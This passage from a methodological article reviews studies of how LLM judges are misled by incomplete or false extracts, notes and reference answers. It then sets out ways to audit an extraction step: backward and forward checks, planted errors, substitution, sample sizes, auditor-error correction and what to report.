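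A difference between the two warnings may explain some of this. Shah and colleagues named a specific defect in the record, and the judge could find the missing fact in the documents. Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge only to ignore something. A warning about an extract should probably name the likely fault, such as missing conditions or side effects, though neither study tested that.

### False assurances and false alarms

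Judges check some claims more carefully than others. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models a computer function to check for security flaws, along with notes about it from an analysis program. Some notes were false. A false assurance described a safety check that didn't exist, and a false alarm described an existing check as missing. The models could refute either by reading the code.

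The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on sound functions from 67% to 79%. The model looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and cleared the function. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. In a further test of seven newer models, false assurances significantly reduced flaw detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any model in the study.

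An incomplete extract probably works like a false assurance. A summary of the trial that reports only pain relief implies there is nothing else to consider, so the judge has no reason to search the source for liver injuries. An invented claim that two patients died would be more like a false alarm, because a judge concerned with safety would probably look for the deaths in the source. If this comparison holds, giving the judge the source will protect better against inventions than against omissions.

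Judges also follow supplied material more when they can't easily read the evidence. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in a system that monitors Bitcoin transactions for crime. The judge saw evidence about a transaction and a risk score from another model, and the researchers changed only the score. When the evidence was a set of anonymous numerical features, all four models flagged every transaction when its score was 0.9 and none when it was 0.1. When the evidence was a readable description of the facts, changing the score altered the verdict of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, in only 15% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B still followed the score in 96%.

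This is partly because the system's prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to the risk level. With a neutral prompt, the effect on readable cases was 10% or less for every model except Llama 8B. Even so, the result suggests that judges are least able to check an extract when the source is long or hard to read, which is usually why developers use an extract.

AI agents show the same tendency. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents put corrupted search results into their final answers 68.0% of the time, and corrupted output from a sub-agent (a second model doing part of the task) 40.1% of the time. The sub-agent rate was still 27.3% when the corrupted output was unrelated to the question or far from the right number.

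### Reference answers that judges ignore

Sometimes judges do the reverse and ignore what they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The judges only had to say whether an answer matched the reference, so they should have accepted answers that matched the wrong one, but many rejected them.

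On science questions with a random wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while the newer GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning seems to help, since accuracy fell to 49.3% for Qwen-3-30B but only to 85.2% for its reasoning version. But telling GPT-4o to think step by step made its results worse on these questions. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from about 49 points to 34.

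Most of the failures occur because the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. When Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that matched what the judge had learned, accuracy barely fell. Accuracy also fell less for facts that change quickly, for which a model is less likely to have learned a firm answer.

These results are consistent with the others. A judge tends to override supplied material that conflicts with a strong prior, and to follow the material where it has no such prior, such as on whether a particular trial had side effects. This remedy is poorly suited to silent corrections. If the source dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920 and the extract has 1919, the extract matches the judge's prior, so the judge can easily miss the difference even when given both texts.

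### Checking the extract in a separate step

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of making models check false assurances. One was to print the cited line of code beside each note. This had no effect, even though the cited lines contradicted the false notes. The result is discouraging for the idea of having an extractor quote a passage beside each claim and leaving the judge to compare them.

Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain shrank to seven points and could have been due to chance. A separate model call that checked each note against the code was more dependable. The judge then saw the confirmed notes and a list of those the code contradicted. On functions not used to develop the method, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Detection by qwen-plus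 rose six points, which was not statistically significant.

The separate call helps because the model can often refute a false claim when asked to. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Listing the contradicted notes also worked better than silently removing them.

However, checking each claim in an extract can't reveal one that is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited version and asked what was missing. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models did well at finding insertions in such pairs, but their scores averaged 56.9% lower for deletions. Those models are now old. The 2026 paper found a similar weakness in judges of AI-written clinical notes. In one example, a judge giving a single overall verdict passed three versions of a note, while a fact-by-fact check found that a fact was missing, and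 a physician agreed. As with coverage scores, a check for omissions has to start from the source.

### Judging the source first

Another approach is to have the judge reach a verdict on the source before it sees the extract. The best evidence comes from judges that grade answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a small model on wrong answers to school maths problems. The model accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the answer with the proposed one in view, and 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two.

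Having the judge solve the task first works only if the judge can solve it correctly. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to help select programs from 96 candidates. On one task, the ordinary method gave high scores to 90 faulty programs in one run and 93 in another, and having the judge solve the task first reduced both figures to zero. On a second task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Gozel also examined 24 default judge set-ups in popular evaluation software. None had the judge solve the task first, and nine used the step-by-step instruction that Zhou had found ineffective.

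The benefit may be smaller for material like an extract. When Liu and Gao had a model check the code first and then reconsider with the notes, detection under false assurances rose by only five points, possibly because the model could revise its first answer. In Zhou's test, the judge's own answer determined the verdict. A developer could keep the verdict on the source unless the judge can quote a source passage that justifies changing it, though this rule is untested.

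The source must also be independent of the extract. Chaughule and colleagues hid the risk score from their judge, but the model that gathered the evidence had already seen it. Simple features of the evidence, such as how many wallets that model had looked up, were still good indicators of whether the score was high or low. Similarly, if a pipeline uses an extract to choose which passages of a long document to show the judge, those passages may omit whatever the extract omitted.

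Judging the source first also requires a judge that can read the whole source, so this method can't be used for many of the long records where extraction helps most.

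## How to audit an extraction step

A team can audit the extraction step by closely examining a sample of cases, even when the judge can't read every source in full. The auditor may be a person or another model. Four tests are useful, and each finds errors that the others miss.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward check | Looks in the source for support for each extracted item | Distortions, inventions, silent corrections | Omissions, and lost context unless the auditor looks for it |
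| Forward check | Lists the source's claims, then looks for each one in the extract | Omissions | Inventions |
| Planted errors | Adds known errors to a copy of the source and follows them through the pipeline | Omission or silent correction of the statements that matter most | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Substitution | Reruns the judge on a human-made extract and on the full source | Extraction errors that change verdicts | The type of error, and errors that happen not to change a verdict in the sample |

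### Backward check

The auditor takes a random sample of extracted items and decides whether the source entails each one. The auditor has to read the whole source, because a sentence that seems to support an item may depend on a condition two pages later. The auditor also has to treat the source as the only authority, so an item that corrects an error in the source without saying so fails the audit, even though the corrected claim is true.

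To find lost context, such as the missing condition in "Pain fell 30%", the auditor also has to ask what the item would mean to someone who hadn't read the source.

Some published validations check only the pipeline's output, so they can't find omissions. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite 51 research papers from short overviews. GPT-5.4 extracted the claims from each rewritten paper and labelled those that contradicted the original, and a second model rechecked them. The researchers examined 97 of the serious contradictions by hand and found that 96% were real. They didn't measure how many false claims the pipeline had missed, because finding them all would take too much labour, and they argue that precision alone is enough to compare agents.

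That argument holds for large differences. The best agent averaged 3.0 serious contradictions per paper and another averaged 10.4, so the pipeline would have to miss far more contradictions in the best agent's papers to reverse their order. But three of the five agents averaged between 9.8 and 10.4, and uneven omissions could easily change the order of those three.

### Forward check

The auditor lists the claims in the source before seeing the extract, then records whether each one is present, changed or absent in the extract. An auditor who starts from the extract tends to overlook what it lacks. It also helps to mark the serious claims while listing them, before anyone knows which ones the extractor dropped.

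An auditor can estimate the omission rate from a few randomly chosen passages in each source, without listing every claim. Sampling this way would have made the test practical for Miyai and colleagues' papers.

A forward list is also reusable. A team that changes its extractor only has to repeat the matching, whereas a backward check has to start again with each new set of extracts. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators labelled the source sentences rather than the extracts, so the same labels served for every extractor in the comparison. They did two practice rounds and discussed their disagreements before labelling the rest independently.

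The result is only as complete as the list. If a model writes the list, it may overlook the same sentences as the extractor.

### Planted errors

Silent corrections and omitted warnings are hard to find in a random sample because few texts contain a false statement or a serious warning. A team can add them deliberately:

1. Copy a clean source and make one change, such as a wrong figure or an added sentence about liver injuries.
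2. Run the extractor on the original and the altered copy.
3. Record whether the planted statement reaches the extract intact, changed or not at all.
4. Run the judge on both extracts and compare how often it flags the altered and clean versions.

Suppose a team does this with 100 texts. The planted error reaches the extract in 70 cases, the extractor omits it in 20, and it corrects it in 10. The judge flags 66 of the altered texts, but it also flags 10 of the 100 clean ones, so some of the 66 flags are false alarms unrelated to the planted error. The difference between the two flag rates, 56 percentage points, is a better measure of detection. A perfect judge could raise that difference only to 70 points, because the other 30 errors never reach the judge.

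*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a study of judges that check AI customer-support agents, shows why the clean copies matter. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program then introduced single errors to make 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six error types. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The reply is much like an extract, because it is the judge's only account of what the agent did.

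Four types of error, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply exactly as it was in the clean run. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. For example, it objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, and most of the faults with the highest flag rates were in refund cases. A weaker judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, which gave it a detection rate of 99%.

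Mohammadi also showed the Qwen model every step and told it to check each one. The model flagged all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 cases in which the program had added an invented promise to the reply. Those promises used only four different sentences. The model flagged one of them, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, and flagged the other three once in 42 cases. A team should therefore plant errors in many different wordings. Otherwise it will measure how well the judge catches a few sentences, not how well it catches a type of error.

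Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, automatic checks found problems in 13, and in each the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is a reason to suspect that tests with planted errors overstate how well a judge catches natural ones.

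### Substitution

The other tests count errors without showing how much they matter to the verdict. For that, the team runs the same judge on the machine's extract, on an extract made by a person and on the full source. Suppose it has 200 texts with known correct verdicts and gets these results:

| What the judge reads | Wrong verdicts | Verdicts that differ from those on the machine extract |
|---|---|---|
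| Machine extract | 40 | – |
| Human-made extract | 24 | 28 |
| Full source | 34 | 36 |

The verdict change rate is 36 out of 200, or 18%. Running the judge again on the same machine-made extracts would show how much of that is chance. In this example the judge does best with a good extract, so the team should improve the extractor rather than remove it. If the full source had given the fewest errors, removing the extraction step would make more sense.

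The person who makes the extracts should follow the extractor's instructions and not know the correct verdicts. Otherwise they will tend to keep the facts that decide each case, and the extractor will look worse than it is. If the source is too long for the judge, the only possible comparison is with human-made extracts.

#### Stage sensitivity

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a definition that fits this test. A system is sensitive to a change at one stage if the change alters its average error rate:

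Δ = (error rate before the change) − (error rate after the change)

Boman applies this definition to stages within a single language model, such as splitting text into tokens and choosing the next token, and reports no experiments. It works equally well for a pipeline. In the example, replacing the machine extract reduces the error rate from 20% to 12%, so Δ is 8 percentage points. If 22 of the 28 changed verdicts were corrections and 6 were new errors, the margin of error on Δ is about 5 points.

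As Boman points out, a positive Δ doesn't prove that the stage is the only cause. Suppose ten verdicts are wrong because the extractor dropped a condition and the judge accepted the vague claim that remained. A better extractor would fix all ten, and so might a more careful judge. If you tested each stage separately, you would then attribute the same ten errors to both and count 20 in total.

A stage can also be at fault even if its sensitivity is zero. If the extractor omits the liver injuries and the judge would have ignored them anyway, replacing either stage alone changes nothing. A team can fairly report that human-made extracts reduced errors by 8 points, but it can't conclude that extraction causes 8 points of error and the judge causes the rest.

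### How many items to check

An extraction step can still make errors even if an audit finds none. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 80 clean items, the error rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 300 clean items.

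Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, and he puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 3.6%. The rule of three gives 3%; his limit is higher because he uses a two-sided interval, which is stricter. The difference between 0% and 3.6% matters in practice because, if 5% of runs were faulty, a 3.6% false alarm rate would mean that 45% of the judge's flags were wrong.

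Confirming a very low distortion rate takes a large sample. By the earlier arithmetic, a pipeline that fails a text for one false claim needs a distortion rate of at most about 0.17%. Confirming that limit would take about 1,750 items with no errors. Even an extractor with a true rate of 0.1% would have only a 17% chance of passing that test.

Because errors cluster within texts, 300 claims from 30 texts provide less information than 300 claims from 300 texts. If each text contributes m claims and the correlation between errors in the same text is ρ, a sample of n claims is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent claims. With ten claims per text and a correlation of 0.1, 300 claims are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. If the audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is then about 1.9% instead of 1%. It is usually better to check a few claims from each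 of many texts.

#### Rare but serious omissions

A random sample can easily miss the omissions that matter most. Suppose 2% of the statements in a set of trial reports describe serious harms. The extractor omits 20% of these and 2% of everything else, for an overall omission rate of 2.4%. A random sample of 300 statements would include only about six that describe serious harms, and there is a 30% chance that the extractor omitted none of them. The audit would then show a low omission rate and no omitted serious harms.

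A stratified sample avoids this by drawing from each group separately. With 150 statements about serious harms and 150 others, the auditor would expect to find 30 omissions among the serious harms and could estimate their omission rate to within about 6 percentage points. To get the overall rate, the auditor must weight each group's rate by its share of the source, which gives 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.4%. Pooling the 300 statements without weighting would give 11%.

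The auditor has to select the serious statements from the source, because the aim is to find any that are missing from the extract. A keyword search is an easy way to find serious statements, but it will miss those with unusual wording, so the auditor also needs to check some of the statements it didn't match.

Dividing the sample by how important each claim is to the question is also useful. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark whether each claim in a chatbot's answer directly addressed the user's question. Only about a quarter did, and all six models tested judged those claims less accurately than the supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for three of the six models. An average over all claims would mostly reflect accuracy on the supplementary ones.

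### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

A model can audit thousands of items, but its mistakes bias the result. Let r be the true error rate, s the auditor's sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) and t its specificity (the share of sound items it passes). The expected share of items that it flags is:

p = rs + (1 − r)(1 − t)

Solving for r gives a corrected estimate:

r = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

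Statisticians published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

Suppose an extractor distorts 2% of claims, and the auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The auditor flags 6.5% of claims, more than three times the true rate, because most of its flags are false alarms. Correcting for the auditor's errors gives the true rate, (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 2%.

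Audits by a model often underestimate omissions, because models tend to mark missing content as present. If the true omission rate is 12% and the auditor has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the measured rate is only 8.1%.

#### Where the correction fails

The team has to estimate s and t from items that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. In the 2% example, suppose the team uses 50 known errors and 200 sound items. Even with an unlimited number of audited claims, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 6%. If people had instead checked 250 random claims without the model, the margin would be under 2 points. For rare errors, a model is therefore more useful for finding candidates for people to confirm than for estimating the rate.

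The estimate also becomes unstable when the auditor is poor, because the margin of error is inversely proportional to s + t − 1, a measure called Youden's J. An auditor that guesses has a J of zero, which makes the formula undefined.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the labelled set contains a different share of errors from the audited set, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A team can therefore use planted errors to measure sensitivity without waiting for enough natural ones. But if the planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the corrected error rate will be too low. Suppose an auditor with 99% specificity finds 88% of planted omissions but only 50% of natural ones. If the true omission rate is 10%, the auditor would flag 5.9% of items, and the corrected rate would be 5.6%.

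The same problem arises when a team measures an auditor's accuracy on one extractor and uses the figures for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one shared correction to both models increased this false deficit to 33.0 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09), but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38).

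Fiedler got more reliable results with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels on a random sample and uses the model only to adjust them:

r = h + λ(p_all − p_sample)

Here h is the error rate people find in the sample, and p_all and p_sample are the shares of items the model flags in the whole set and in the sample. The weight λ depends on how well the model's flags track the human labels. If they don't track them at all, λ is zero and the estimate is just h. If people find errors in 2% of a sample, and the auditor in the earlier example flags 6% of the sample and 6.5% of the whole set, λ is about 0.24 and the estimate is 2.1%. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but with that judge it overstated the lead as 14 to 15 points.

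### Auditors that make the same mistakes

Using several models as auditors helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If k auditors' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent auditors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine models, which makes it equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above 2.6.

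All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these errors, the models reported a contradiction where there was none. A team that accepted unanimous verdicts without further checks would have accepted all 51 errors.

Choosing more varied models reduces shared errors somewhat but does not eliminate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained after changing the model family, prompt style or training seed. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

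Sampling the same model repeatedly helps even less. Mohammadi had the step-checking judge assess each run three times and took the majority verdict. The majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three samples flagged the run.

An auditor that uses the same model as the extractor is likely to share its blind spots, although these studies tested judges rather than auditors of extracts. A program that compares names and numbers with the source makes different mistakes from a language model, and so does a person who reads a small random sample. Planted errors can expose a shared blind spot because the team already knows the right answers.

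### Human agreement and cost

People don't fully agree on what counts as a claim, which limits how precise an omission rate can be. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators agreed fairly well on whether each of 60 sentences contained a claim, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was lower when annotators broke claims into parts, at 0.64 for the subject, 0.65 for the object and 0.46 for the relation between them. Many of the disagreements came from complex sentences with several claims.

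Agreement on whole lists of claims is harder to measure. Correcting for chance requires counting the claims that both annotators left out, and that number has no limit. Researchers often use F1 instead, treating one annotator's list as the answer key for the other's. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.93 for finding the statements in 60 health videos.

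*VISTA* (2025), which checks claims in conversations, reports an F1 of 0.86 between its annotators' lists of claims. The annotators edited the same machine-generated list, which probably increased their agreement. If two lists are equally long, an F1 of 0.86 means that each omits 14% of the claims on the other. An omission rate of 12% could therefore reflect disagreement about what to list as much as a fault in the extractor.

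More detailed guidelines may not stop people from disagreeing about which claims to list. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* reports disagreement that persisted through several rounds of guideline revision, although two people annotated only three of the same documents. A team can reduce the problem by having two people agree on the list of claims before anyone sees the extract. The auditor then only has to decide whether the extract contains each claim.

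Raters can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three researchers rated extracted claims by answering yes or no, and all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on which quality they were rating.

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three professional annotators check it against web pages. At that price, auditing 300 items would cost about $2,250, and 1,750 items about $13,000. An extraction audit should be cheaper per item if the source is short, because the auditor already has the source and usually doesn't need to search the web. Long or specialised sources, such as medical records, may cost more.

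### Designing a pipeline for auditing

Audits are much easier if the extractor records where in the source each item came from. The auditor can then go straight to the passage, and a program can highlight every part of the source that an item came from. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* describes a similar display for comparing annotators. The unhighlighted text is a good place to start looking for omissions, though an item may still leave out a number or a condition from a highlighted sentence.

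Recording passages also makes human labels easier to check. Niwa and colleagues' annotators saved the web address and passage behind each judgment. Two other people later relabelled 50 claims using the saved passages, and all the labels matched for 94% of the claims. This confirms that the annotators had read the passages correctly, but the two relabellers wouldn't have seen contrary evidence elsewhere on the page.

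When a form field is marked "not found" rather than left blank, the auditor has a definite statement to check against the document. Sampling these entries separately amounts to a forward check for forms.

Teams should also keep the raw model outputs and record which parser version produced each result. *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several small models answer questions and vote. During development, the researchers found that their parser was too strict about some yes-or-no answers, such as "A: Yes". They fixed the rule and rescored the stored responses without running the models again. Every results file records its parser version, and the program stops if someone tries to combine votes from different versions.

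Ren and colleagues also test that the parser doesn't mistake an ordinary "yes" or "no" in an explanation for the final answer. The parser's average success rate of 99.93% wouldn't reveal this error, because it only measures how often the parser finds an answer.

The audit record should also include the version of the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi repeated his reply-only test on the same replies with a newer version of that software, the judge's flag rates for the faults it couldn't see fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge still couldn't distinguish the faulty runs from the clean ones.

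### What to report

A published pipeline should report these figures, each with the number of items checked and a margin of error:

- the non-entailment rate from a backward check
- the omission rate from a forward check, with a separate rate for serious content
- the share of planted errors that reach the judge, and how often the judge flags the altered and clean texts
- the verdict change rate, alongside the rate at which verdicts change when the judge sees the same extract twice
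- the sensitivity and specificity of any model used as an auditor

Existing guidance covers parts of this list, but only as recommendations to other researchers. Fiedler's seven-point checklist for evaluations that use a language model as a judge includes reporting sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals, stating whether the results were corrected, and weakening claims when the judge is poor. None of its points concerns content that the judge never receives. Mohammadi recommends comparing flag rates on faulty and clean runs, and separating the faults that reach the judge's input from those that don't.

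Papers also differ in which measures they report. Metropolitansky and Larson report entailment and coverage, and their test for lost context measures a kind of verdict change. Miyai and colleagues report only precision, so their counts of contradictions are best read as minimums.
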